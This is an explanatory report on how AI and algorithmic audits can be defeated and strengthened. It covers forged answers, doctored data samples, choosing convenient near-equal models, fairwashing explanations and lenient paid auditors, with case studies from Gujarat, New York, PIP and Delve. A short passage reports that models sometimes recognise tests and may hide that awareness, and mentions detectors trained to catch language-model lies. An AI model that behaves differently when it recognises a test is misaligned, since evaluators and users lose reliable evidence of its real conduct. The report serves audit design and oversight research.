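An auditor could try to train software to detect altered answers instead of collecting canaries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on 1,500 small classifiers trained on artificial data. Their simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to a question with its answer to a different one, and the researchers trained software to detect the substitution.

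The detectors did no better than chance when given only yes-or-no answers, regardless of their size or the number of questions. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random altered answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the detectors were also given the raw number behind each answer, and by about another 0.11 when they were given the model's internal calculations. The calculations nearest the input were especially useful, probably because they retain information about the question that later ones have lost. A developer would also find it harder to forge many layers of calculations than to change one answer.

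Internal access made much less difference when the task was to estimate a fairness gap from honest answers. Asking more questions and using a larger estimating program helped more. An auditor who trusts the provider's answers should therefore negotiate for more of them, while one who doesn't should press for access to the model's internals. That access is harder to get for the EU's notified bodies, which may inspect a model itself only after exhausting other means.

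These classifiers had only five inputs each, so their exact scores are weak evidence about commercial systems. Detectors can also fail on tricks that weren't in their training data. In a separate experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With full access to the models' internals and plenty of data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds.

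### When the provider chooses the data

In some audits, the provider gives the auditor a sample of its past decisions, and the auditor calculates the results from that sample. A dishonest provider can choose or alter the records so that the sample looks fair when the full data do not. A supervisor with access to the full data could compare the two. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examined how often that comparison would reveal the manipulation.

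The study used seven datasets, most of them about income, work and public services in the United States, and measured fairness by the ratio of two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A common pass mark is 0.8. The simulated provider used several methods of making a sample look fair, and kept drawing samples until one passed seven statistical tests of whether it matched the full data. The table gives the highest ratio the provider achieved without failing any of the tests.

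| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income, newer census data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests prevented the provider from reaching the pass mark of 0.8 in four of the seven datasets. In two of the others, the true ratio was fairly close to 0.8, so the provider needed only small changes. The bank fraud data are more worrying, because the true ratio was just 0.35. Only about 1% of outcomes in that dataset were positive, so a few records could change the ratio greatly while barely affecting the sample as a whole. A hiring tool that shortlists very few applicants might have the same weakness.

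The tests were good at catching samples in which the provider had altered people's characteristics, but much worse at catching samples that kept real records in a more favourable mix. Different tests caught different manipulations, so Lafargue and colleagues recommend using several together. However, this makes honest providers more likely to be flagged. Each test wrongly flags about 5% of honest samples, so a supervisor who treats any single failure as fraud could wrongly flag up to 35% of them, though the real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap.

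Larger samples made manipulation harder in almost every case. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by drawing the sample themselves, or by requesting further samples that the provider hasn't had time to prepare. They still need some assurance that the full dataset is genuine, because the provider usually holds that too.

### When a model recognises the test

Developers' system cards from 2026 report that models sometimes recognise tests, so an honest provider can publish accurate test results that are a poor guide to how its model treats customers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far, and its card for Mythos 5 adds that a model doesn't always reveal this awareness in what it writes. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that such awareness limits what the company's behavioural tests can establish.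 Auditors therefore need evidence from ordinary use even when nobody has tampered with the answers.

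## Can a provider pass by searching for a model that happens to pass?

A provider doesn't have to tamper with an audit if it can find a model that gives the answers the provider wants. Developers often train hundreds of candidate models before choosing one, and many will be about equally accurate overall but make different decisions about particular people. A provider can pick the candidate whose decisions suit it, sell that model to customers and show the same model to auditors.

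### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers call a collection of near-equal models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, define it by loss, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from what really happened, calculated on data that the developer kept out of training. If the best model's loss is L*, the set contains every model f for which:

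L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L*

If the best loss is 0.200 and the tolerance, ε, is 1%, the set includes any model with a loss up to 0.202. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) instead adds the tolerance to the reference model's error, which would put the limit at 0.210. A claim that a model is "within 1% of the best" is therefore hard to judge until the provider says which definition it used.

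Suppose a lender tests three models on 1,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows:

| Model | Wrong predictions | Decision on Dana, a new applicant | Women's approval rate, as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | Approve | 78% |
| B | 201 | Refuse | 83% |
| C | 202 | Approve | 91% |

All three models are within 1% of the best. If A and B never made the same mistake, their decisions would differ on 401 of the 1,000 loans, though in practice many of their mistakes would overlap. Suppose the lender has refused Dana and she complains. The lender can point to model B and truthfully say that a model within 1% of the best refuses her too. Dana can't answer this unless she knows about A and C. Model B also passes a fairness test with a pass mark of 80%, which makes the lender's choice look responsible.

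### Editing a trained model

Chou and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting a convenient model. In hard manipulation, the provider trains a model normally and then edits the numbers inside it to change a particular result. In soft manipulation, the provider trains many models by defensible methods and keeps one that gives the desired result.

The researchers proved when a hard edit can change one person's prediction without changing anyone else's. Many models, including neural networks and collections of decision trees, turn each person's data into a list of learned features. They multiply the features by a list of weights, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. If Dana's list of features isn't a weighted combination of other people's lists, the provider can change the weights to move her total by any chosen amount without changing the other totals. If two people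 have identical lists, their totals always change by the same amount. The provider can single out anyone in the test data if, and only if, nobody's list is a weighted combination of the others, which requires at least as many weights as there are distinct people.

The edited model must also stay within the tolerance. Chou and colleagues measured loss by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Suppose the unedited model has the best score, 0.2, and the tolerance is 1% of that score. In a test on 2,000 people, the squared errors can rise by a total of 0.002 × 2,000 = 4. Raising one person's predicted probability from 0.4 to 0.9 when the true outcome is 0 adds only 0.9² − 0.4² = 0.65. In a test on 200 people, the total can rise by only 0.4, so the same change would exceed the limit. But raising the prediction to 0.51,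 enough to reverse a decision with a cut-off of 0.5, would add only 0.1.

The experiments used four public datasets that are common in fairness research:

- HELOC, about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit;
- COMPAS, 5,278 Florida defendants, with a prediction of whether police would arrest them again;
- Adult, 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, with a prediction of whether they earned over $50,000;
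- German credit, 1,000 loan applicants.

Of about 13,000 people in the validation data, the researchers could reverse the decision for all but one while keeping the Brier score within 1%. They could push the prediction as far as 0.9 or 0.1 for 99.9% of people in HELOC and Adult, 91% in COMPAS and 30% in German credit, where each person counts for more of the score because there are only 200. Changing the prediction for a new applicant like Dana would be easier still, because it doesn't count towards the model's test score.

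However, hard edits can leave obvious traces. Separating 2,164 groups of people in COMPAS required a model with 24,000 decision trees, which is so large that anyone who opened the file would question its size.

### Choosing among honestly trained models

To study soft manipulation, Chou and colleagues first found a reference model through an ordinary search, as an analyst with no stake in the result might. They then trained a larger pool of 2,398 to 2,782 models per dataset, varying the data cleaning, the type of model, its settings and the random numbers used in training. They counted a person's decision as reversible if at least one model in the pool was within the tolerance and gave that person a different decision from the reference model's.

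| Dataset | Reversible within 0.1% | Within 1% | Within 1%, with extra checks | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Adult | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The extra checks covered how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities were realistic and, where the data allowed, whether it treated groups less equally than the reference model did.

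These percentages count people for whom some suitable model exists, and different people may need different models. The method is therefore more useful to a firm in a dispute over a single decision than to one trying to change thousands of decisions at once the way it wants. The German credit figures also come from only 200 people and from models trained on very little data, which probably makes the models disagree more.

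### Reversing an estimate about wildfires

The same methods can change an estimate about a whole population. Chou and colleagues used records of 17,910 days of wildfire in California from 2003 to 2020, on 380 of which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained models on present-day weather, then asked how likely such growth would have been in the cooler climate before industrialisation. The result is the fraction of attributable risk:

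1 − (average predicted risk in the pre-industrial climate) / (observed risk today)

Today's risk of extreme growth is 380/17,910, or about 2.1% per fire day. The reference model gave a fraction of 0.32, which means the risk would have been about 1.4% without climate change. The researchers searched 3,200 candidates and found models with Brier scores within 1% of the reference model's, but with fractions ranging from −0.11 to 0.48. A negative fraction implies that climate change made extreme growth less likely. Hard edits could produce any fraction from −15.3 to 1.0.

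With the extra accuracy checks, neither method could turn the estimate negative, but soft manipulation could still lower it to 0.01. A company facing a claim for climate damage could present the resulting model as evidence that its emissions hardly mattered. Court cases often concern a single fire, and estimates for single days were even easier to manipulate. On 89% of the 380 extreme days, at least one near-equal model reversed the direction of the effect. With the extra checks, this was still possible on 72% of the days.

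Estimates like this are especially vulnerable because the test data only cover today's climate. Nobody can observe fires in the pre-industrial climate, so two models can make similar predictions about real fires but give very different answers to the question that matters in court. A provider's claim about what would have happened without its product could have the same weakness.

### What an auditor can detect

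Chou and colleagues worked out which manipulations an auditor would catch as the auditor's access increases, assuming that the provider wants to avoid telling an outright lie.

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | Passes, because the provider can describe the edit vaguely, for instance as "post-processing" | Passes, because the provider can justify a "model search" as normal practice |
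| Permission to query the model as well | Passes, because the answers don't reveal edited numbers | Passes, because the chosen model answers consistently |
| The training data and code as well | Caught, because the code leads to the original, unedited model | Passes, because the code and data reproduce the chosen model |
| A search plan registered in advance as well | Caught, for the same reason | Caught if the model doesn't come from the plan |

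The third row is the most important for regulators. An auditor could read all the code behind the final model, rerun the training and get an identical model, and still find no sign of soft manipulation. The evidence is in the candidates that the provider discarded. The EU's requirement to file "all test reports" is little help, since the provider holds the only records. Comparing the audited model with the one that customers use wouldn't help either, because they are the same.

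The researchers also reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards. Providers do not have to register a search plan in any of the sectors covered, although some scientists do so voluntarily. The researchers found that the EU AI Act lets authorities obtain a high-risk system's model and training data on request or in some cases. Authorities could use that access to detect an edited model, but not one the provider chose because it happened to pass.

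There is no documented case of a company doing this to pass an audit. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell how often it happens. It can also happen without bad intent, because a developer who tells an AI coding agent to improve a particular result might get a manipulated model without realising it.

### Fitting a flattering explanation to an unfair model

A provider can also keep an unfair model and search for a misleading explanation of it, a practice known as fairwashing. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this when an auditor asks for a simple set of rules that explains a complex model's decisions. Their program, LaundryML, searched for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agreed with the model but treated two groups more equally. It minimised a combined penalty:

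(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × gap between the groups + λ × number of rules

A larger β puts more weight on looking fair, and a larger λ favours shorter lists. On the Adult data, the real model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. LaundryML found rules that matched 90.8% of the model's decisions and showed a gap of only 5.8 points. On the Florida defendants, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but the rules matched only 74.8% of decisions, so an alert auditor would have had good reason to object. Explaining one rejection at a time was easier. For each rejected woman examined in the Adult data, LaundryML could find rules that agreed with the rejection and showed no gap among similar people.

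Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that an auditor usually can't expose such rules by trying them on new people, because the misleading explanations match the model's decisions about new people almost as well. The explanations often matched other models' decisions too. In one test, an explanation that matched 95% of the original model's decisions matched 93% to 95% of three other models' decisions. A close match is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is honest.

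Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues looked for a better signal in *Washing The Unwashable*. They proved that even an honest explanation will normally make an unfair model look somewhat fairer. Suppose the explanation predicts "yes" for 90% of the people the model accepts and 10% of those it rejects, in both groups. A real gap of 5 points between the groups' acceptance rates then shrinks to 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 points. A dishonest explanation tends to make different mistakes for each group, for example by wrongly predicting "yes" more often for the group that the model disfavours. The researchers' detector, FRAUD-Detect, flags an explanation when the two groups' error rates differ by more than a chosen threshold.

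They also tested a cheat who knew about the detector. With a threshold of 0.2 on the COMPAS data, the cheat could hide a gap of 21.4 points completely. At 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points, so it could still hide half of the gap. An even stricter threshold would catch more cheats, but at the risk of accusing honest providers whose explanations happened to make uneven mistakes.

Some researchers also use "fairwashing" to mean showing auditors a fairer model than customers get. An auditor can catch this by checking the answers against the public service. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues found in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that this check can work even when the two sources don't match perfectly. In an experiment on the Adult data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names, with 94.2% accuracy, and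 still detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks. But the auditor must measure that accuracy independently, because a provider that supplies the figure can exaggerate the expected number of mismatches and hide its manipulation among them.

A provider can avoid most of these detectors by choosing a model whose accurate explanation already looks good. *X-hacking* calls this "lying through omission" because the explanation is true and the provider only leaves out the search that produced it.

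### Choosing a fairer model at no cost

An honest lender in Dana's case could use the same freedom to pick model C, which makes two more mistakes per 1,000 loans than A but treats women and men much more equally. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy. Finding the least discriminatory one is much harder, although Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a way to search exhaustively among simple linear lending models. Picking at random from the near-equal set could harm applicants, because the chosen model may be much more discriminatory than the best available, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes.

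US discrimination law gives some companies a reason to look. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases:

1. The person suing shows that a neutral-looking practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
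2. The employer shows that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The person suing shows that the employer could have met the same goal, without undue hardship, by a less discriminatory method.

Near-equal models matter at the third step, but a rejected applicant can hardly search for them without the model or its training data. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that companies should have to show that they made a reasonable search themselves, though this is not settled law.

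In lending, the legal pressure has weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of lenders, removed the disparate impact test from its credit discrimination rules, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect in July, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the statute. The CFPB distinguished the credit statute from other discrimination laws that allow disparate impact claims, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, so the provider of a hiring tool shouldn't assume the new rule protects it.

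Even a search in good faith can pick the wrong model, because a good fairness score, like the best of many benchmark scores, may be luck. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using ten different splits into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair type on average, with a gap of about 20 points between men and women. On its luckiest split the gap was 6.7 points, and it looked like the fairest of the four. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It finds that developers can nearly always find a fairer model for people whose outcomes they already know, but that it is harder to tell whether the model will be fairer for the next applicants.

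### Registering the search in advance

The most direct remedy is to make the provider commit to its search before it starts. The provider would file a plan with an outsider, listing the data, types of model and settings it will try. An auditor could later check whether the final model came from that plan. Chou and colleagues point to drug trials, where researchers must register their statistical analysis in advance. They consider this cheap and straightforward for a single analysis, such as expert evidence in a lawsuit.

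The plan also has to specify how the provider will choose the final model. If it lists 2,500 candidates and allows any model within 1% of the best, the provider still has plenty of freedom to pick one that happens to pass. A rule such as "the fairest model within 1% of the lowest loss, averaged over ten test sets" would remove most of that freedom and still let an honest provider choose model C.

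Researchers file the plan for a drug trial before the patients' results exist, but AI developers often already have their data. A lender, for example, could use its past loans to run the whole search in private, find the model it wants and then register a plan that produces it. An auditor could make this much harder by choosing the random numbers for training, or supplying new test data, after the provider has filed its plan.

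Registration is also awkward for products that change constantly, because developers can't foresee every future aim or measure. Chou and colleagues suggest that providers of these products keep dated copies of each model. The lender would then have to answer Dana's complaint with the model that refused her, not a more convenient one trained later. Keeping copies requires little beyond storage, but it doesn't show how the provider chose the original model. They also suggest proofs of training, which can expose hard edits, and publicly available general-purpose models with fewer settings to adjust.

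### Reporting how much the answer varies

A sensitivity report would show the results of many reasonable models instead of one. A court would learn that the wildfire estimate was 0.32 but that near-equal models gave estimates from −0.11 to 0.48. Dana would learn that two of the lender's three models approved her. Such a report is useful even when nobody has cheated, because a decision that depends on an arbitrary technical choice probably deserves human review.

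Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that changing only how they evaluated a model could produce widely different fairness scores. A sensitivity report should therefore cover changes to the evaluation as well as to the model.

Such a report takes a lot of computing. Training 2,500 models on a spreadsheet of loans is feasible, but no company will train 2,500 large language models for an auditor. Listing every model that performs about equally well is generally impossible, so someone has to decide which ones to include. A dishonest provider could leave out models whose results contradict its claims, unless the auditor runs its own search or the provider has registered the list in advance.

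When the two sides in a dispute have different models, they could also use the Reconcile algorithm. It finds groups of people for whom the models' predictions differ, compares those predictions with real outcomes, corrects the model that was further off, and repeats. Chou and colleagues tested it with a rival model that a manipulator had chosen to reverse a particular decision by the reference model. Both models ended up giving the manipulator's decision in 6.5% of cases on the HELOC dataset, 8.6% on Adult, 31% on COMPAS and 42% on German credit. That was two to seven times as often as with a randomly chosen rival, partly because a random rival often gave the same decision as the reference model from the start. On Adult, the two models still gave different decisions in another 71% of cases.

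### Requiring several measures at once

A regulator could require a model to do well on several measures of accuracy and fairness. In the soft manipulation experiments, these extra checks reduced the share of reversible decisions by about a quarter to two-fifths. The checks require few resources, but more than a third of the German credit decisions remained reversible.

The regulator has to choose the measures before the provider sees its results. Otherwise the provider can report measures selectively, as *Fairness Hacking* (2023) warns. The regulator also has to avoid making the limits too strict. When Chou and colleagues first applied their ranking check to the wildfire models, every model failed, including the honest reference model, and they had to loosen the check. Each additional check can exclude a model like C, so a regulator that sets too many strict limits on accuracy may leave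 an honest provider with no fairer model to choose.

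## Why do paid auditors and certifiers approve false claims?

A company usually chooses its own outside examiner, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An examiner that refuses to approve a client's claim therefore risks losing the client. The people who would gain most from a strict examination, such as job applicants whom a CV-screening tool rejects, have no say in who carries it out.

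Suppose three firms offer to audit the CV tool. The first would run its own test, find that women reach the shortlist at 83% of the men's rate, and refuse to confirm the provider's 97%. The second would check some of the provider's records. The third would copy the 97% into a letter, and it can charge the least because it does almost no work. A provider that knows its tool is unfair will prefer the third firm, and an honest provider in a hurry might also hire it for its low price. If enough providers choose the third firm, the careful firms lose business.

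Examiners also have reasons to be honest. If a firm were known for approving anything, nobody would trust its reports, and it could lose its licence or be sued. But these risks only deter false reports that are likely to be discovered. An experiment in India measured how often auditors gave in to pressure from their clients, and how their reports changed when researchers removed most of that pressure.

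### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor measures the factory's pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator, but the factory hires and pays the auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. Yet factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

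Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
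| Who paid? | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Did anyone repeat the measurements? | Only near the end, and without the auditors' knowledge | Yes, for a random 20% of readings |
| Did the auditor's pay depend on accuracy? | No | Yes, from the second year |

For the repeat measurements, called back-checks, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which plants would get one. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

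Under the old system, the largest discrepancy was for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings.

A cluster of results just under a limit can arise without fraud. Factories might clean up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set a limit that most of them could narrowly meet. In either case, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster, and they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors were apparently writing down a safe-looking number without measuring anything, which made the cleanest plants look dirtier than they were.

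Across all pollutants, about 44% of back-check readings at these plants exceeded the limit, but the auditors reported only about a third as many violations. They falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The finding also counts against the view from psychology that auditors closely involved in a client's interests can't be impartial, whatever the rules.

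Factories under the new system then cut their pollution, and about six months after the last audits their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old system. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over a limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off, so factories had good reason to fear an honest report. Honest audits of AI systems might achieve much less if authorities rarely acted on them.

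The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but this comparison was not randomised. The changes also probably depend on each other. A factory could still bribe an auditor who was paid well from a central fund if nobody checked the auditor's work. And if factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract customers, even with someone checking their work.

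AI audits would be harder to back-check than chimney measurements. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest auditors who tested the CV tool on different CVs could get ratios of 83% and 95% by chance. An accuracy bonus would then reward luck unless both auditors used the same CVs or a much larger sample.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

In New York State, private garages run the mandatory emissions tests for cars. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. A mechanic can connect the testing equipment to a cleaner car of the same model, or erase the fault codes in the failing car's computer shortly before the test.

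*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage can earn far more from a loyal customer's repairs than from the test. The paper cites an estimate of $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one model of Jeep, and a typical gross margin of 50%. If a garage failed 100 of these Jeeps and lost five owners who would have had all their repairs done there, it would lose $5,500 a year in margin, about twice the fees for all 100 tests at the higher test price. A failed car may bring in some immediate repair work, but its owner can take that work elsewhere.

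Garages with more rivals nearby passed a higher share of cars. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area. Only 7% of cars failed, so this rise is equivalent to passing slightly more than one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail. The effect of each additional rival shrank as the number of rivals grew.

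This study was not an experiment, and cars in areas with many garages might differ in ways the data didn't capture. But several other results point to competition as the cause. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. Competition had a larger effect on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which still had to win customers, were more likely than established ones to become lenient in response to competition.

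New York had already adopted one part of the Gujarat reform, a fixed price, but that wasn't enough to prevent leniency while drivers could still choose the garage. The state also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on inspectors in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109, but Bennett and colleagues still found signs of leniency in tests from that period.

The New York results suggest that having more AI auditors may not improve AI audits. More auditors would mean shorter queues, which the EU badly needs as it designates notified bodies for AI. But if clients can choose freely and prefer an easy pass, each new auditor also gives them another chance to find one. Something similar seems to have happened with corporate bonds, whose issuers also pay for their ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite a study which found that ratings rose when a third rating agency entered the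 market.

### The PIP breast implants

Even an examiner that isn't trying to please its client can approve a false claim if it checks only where the client expects. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its official file. Around 300,000 women in dozens of countries received PIP implants. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body whose approval allowed PIP to use the CE mark.

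TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design file and PIP's quality system, the set of procedures for making the implants consistently. The file described the approved gel, so the product complied as documented. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the truth from the certifier. Staff removed evidence of the unapproved gel before the visits.

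After surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often, French regulators inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it did what the law required and that PIP deceived it too.

The EU's Court of Justice considered that defence in a case brought by Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In February 2017 the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But it had to be vigilant, and if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court left national law to determine when a notified body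 that culpably failed in its duties had to compensate patients.

National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any evidence that should have prompted it to investigate further. In France, a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the reversal in October 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

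The European Commission had already concluded that announced visits were inadequate. In September 2013 it recommended that notified bodies for medical devices visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. It also recommended that they compare the amount of approved raw material a manufacturer had bought with the number of products it had made. PIP could hide drums of silicone before a visit, but it would have had trouble passing this check because it hadn't bought enough approved gel to account for its implants. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years.

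The AI Act's annex on outside assessment doesn't require any of a notified body's periodic audits to be unannounced. An assessor could still compare records that different people keep. For example, a provider that claims to have run 50,000 safety tests should have a bill for the computing power, and the supplier who sent it has no reason to make the tests look better.

The PIP case is weaker evidence about auditors' incentives than the Gujarat study. None of these rulings depended on TÜV Rheinland knowing about the silicone, and the same announced visits might have fooled an examiner paid by the state. The fee may still have mattered indirectly, since a certifier that insisted on searching invoices when the law didn't require it would have cost more and annoyed its clients.

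### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies pass security audits. Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security measures, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. AI companies use these documents to reassure business customers, although the documents don't cover how an AI model behaves.

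In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the start-up of selling fake compliance. The author claims to work for a former customer and to have investigated with people at other customers, after an email told them that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports. The main allegations are:

- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any independent review took place.
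- It gave customers ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never happened.
- The audit firms approved the results without checking them, and more than 99% of Delve's recent customers went through just two of these firms.
- Of 494 leaked reports, 493 were nearly identical, down to the same typing error, according to a summary in WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.
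- All 259 of the reports that covered a period of months, rather than a single date, recorded no security incidents.

Delve's founders deny the accusations. In a video on 3 April, they called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to the business magazine Inc. The company also says that independent auditors signed the audit reports and that it never signed one itself.

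This last point doesn't answer the main allegation, because Delve could have written the conclusions even if an independent firm signed every report. The auditors' working papers would help settle this. An auditor that tested a customer's security should have notes of what it examined, dated before the conclusions. The template defence is more plausible, because security reports follow a common structure and customers of one software company may well use similar measures. It would be less convincing for passages that are supposed to describe what an auditor found at a particular customer. Comparing the leaked reports with those of a rival's customers would show how much repetition is normal.

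DeepDelver is anonymous and hostile to Delve, but parts of the account are embarrassing to DeepDelver too. DeepDelver says their company adopted Delve's ready-made policies, which it knew were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them. To win business, it also used a web page that listed security measures it had never taken. If this is true, the company was misleading its own customers and had a reason not to ask hard questions about the audit.

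According to the same account, Delve offered help with SOC 2 for $15,000, then cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test of the customer's defences against hackers. If the whole $6,000 went to the hacking test, that would be $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits. As in Gujarat, a price below the likely cost of the work is a reason to ask whether anyone did it, but it isn't proof, because start-ups often sell at a loss to win customers.

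If Delve did send most of its customers to two audit firms, those firms had even more reason to be lenient than an ordinary auditor, which loses only one fee if it annoys a client. If one of the firms failed several of Delve's customers, Delve could send the rest elsewhere, and the firm could lose hundreds of fees.

The allegations against Delve have reached a US court. In March 2026 hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, widely used software for connecting programs to AI models, and Mercor, which recruits experts to produce AI training data, suffered a data breach. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 documents through Delve. In April, two people sued Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker in a federal court in Texas, according to ComplianceHub, a website for compliance professionals. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. This is a stronger claim than that 493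 reports were nearly identical, since an honest auditor could produce repetitive reports. ComplianceHub noted that the claims were unproven and that no court had found any of the defendants liable.

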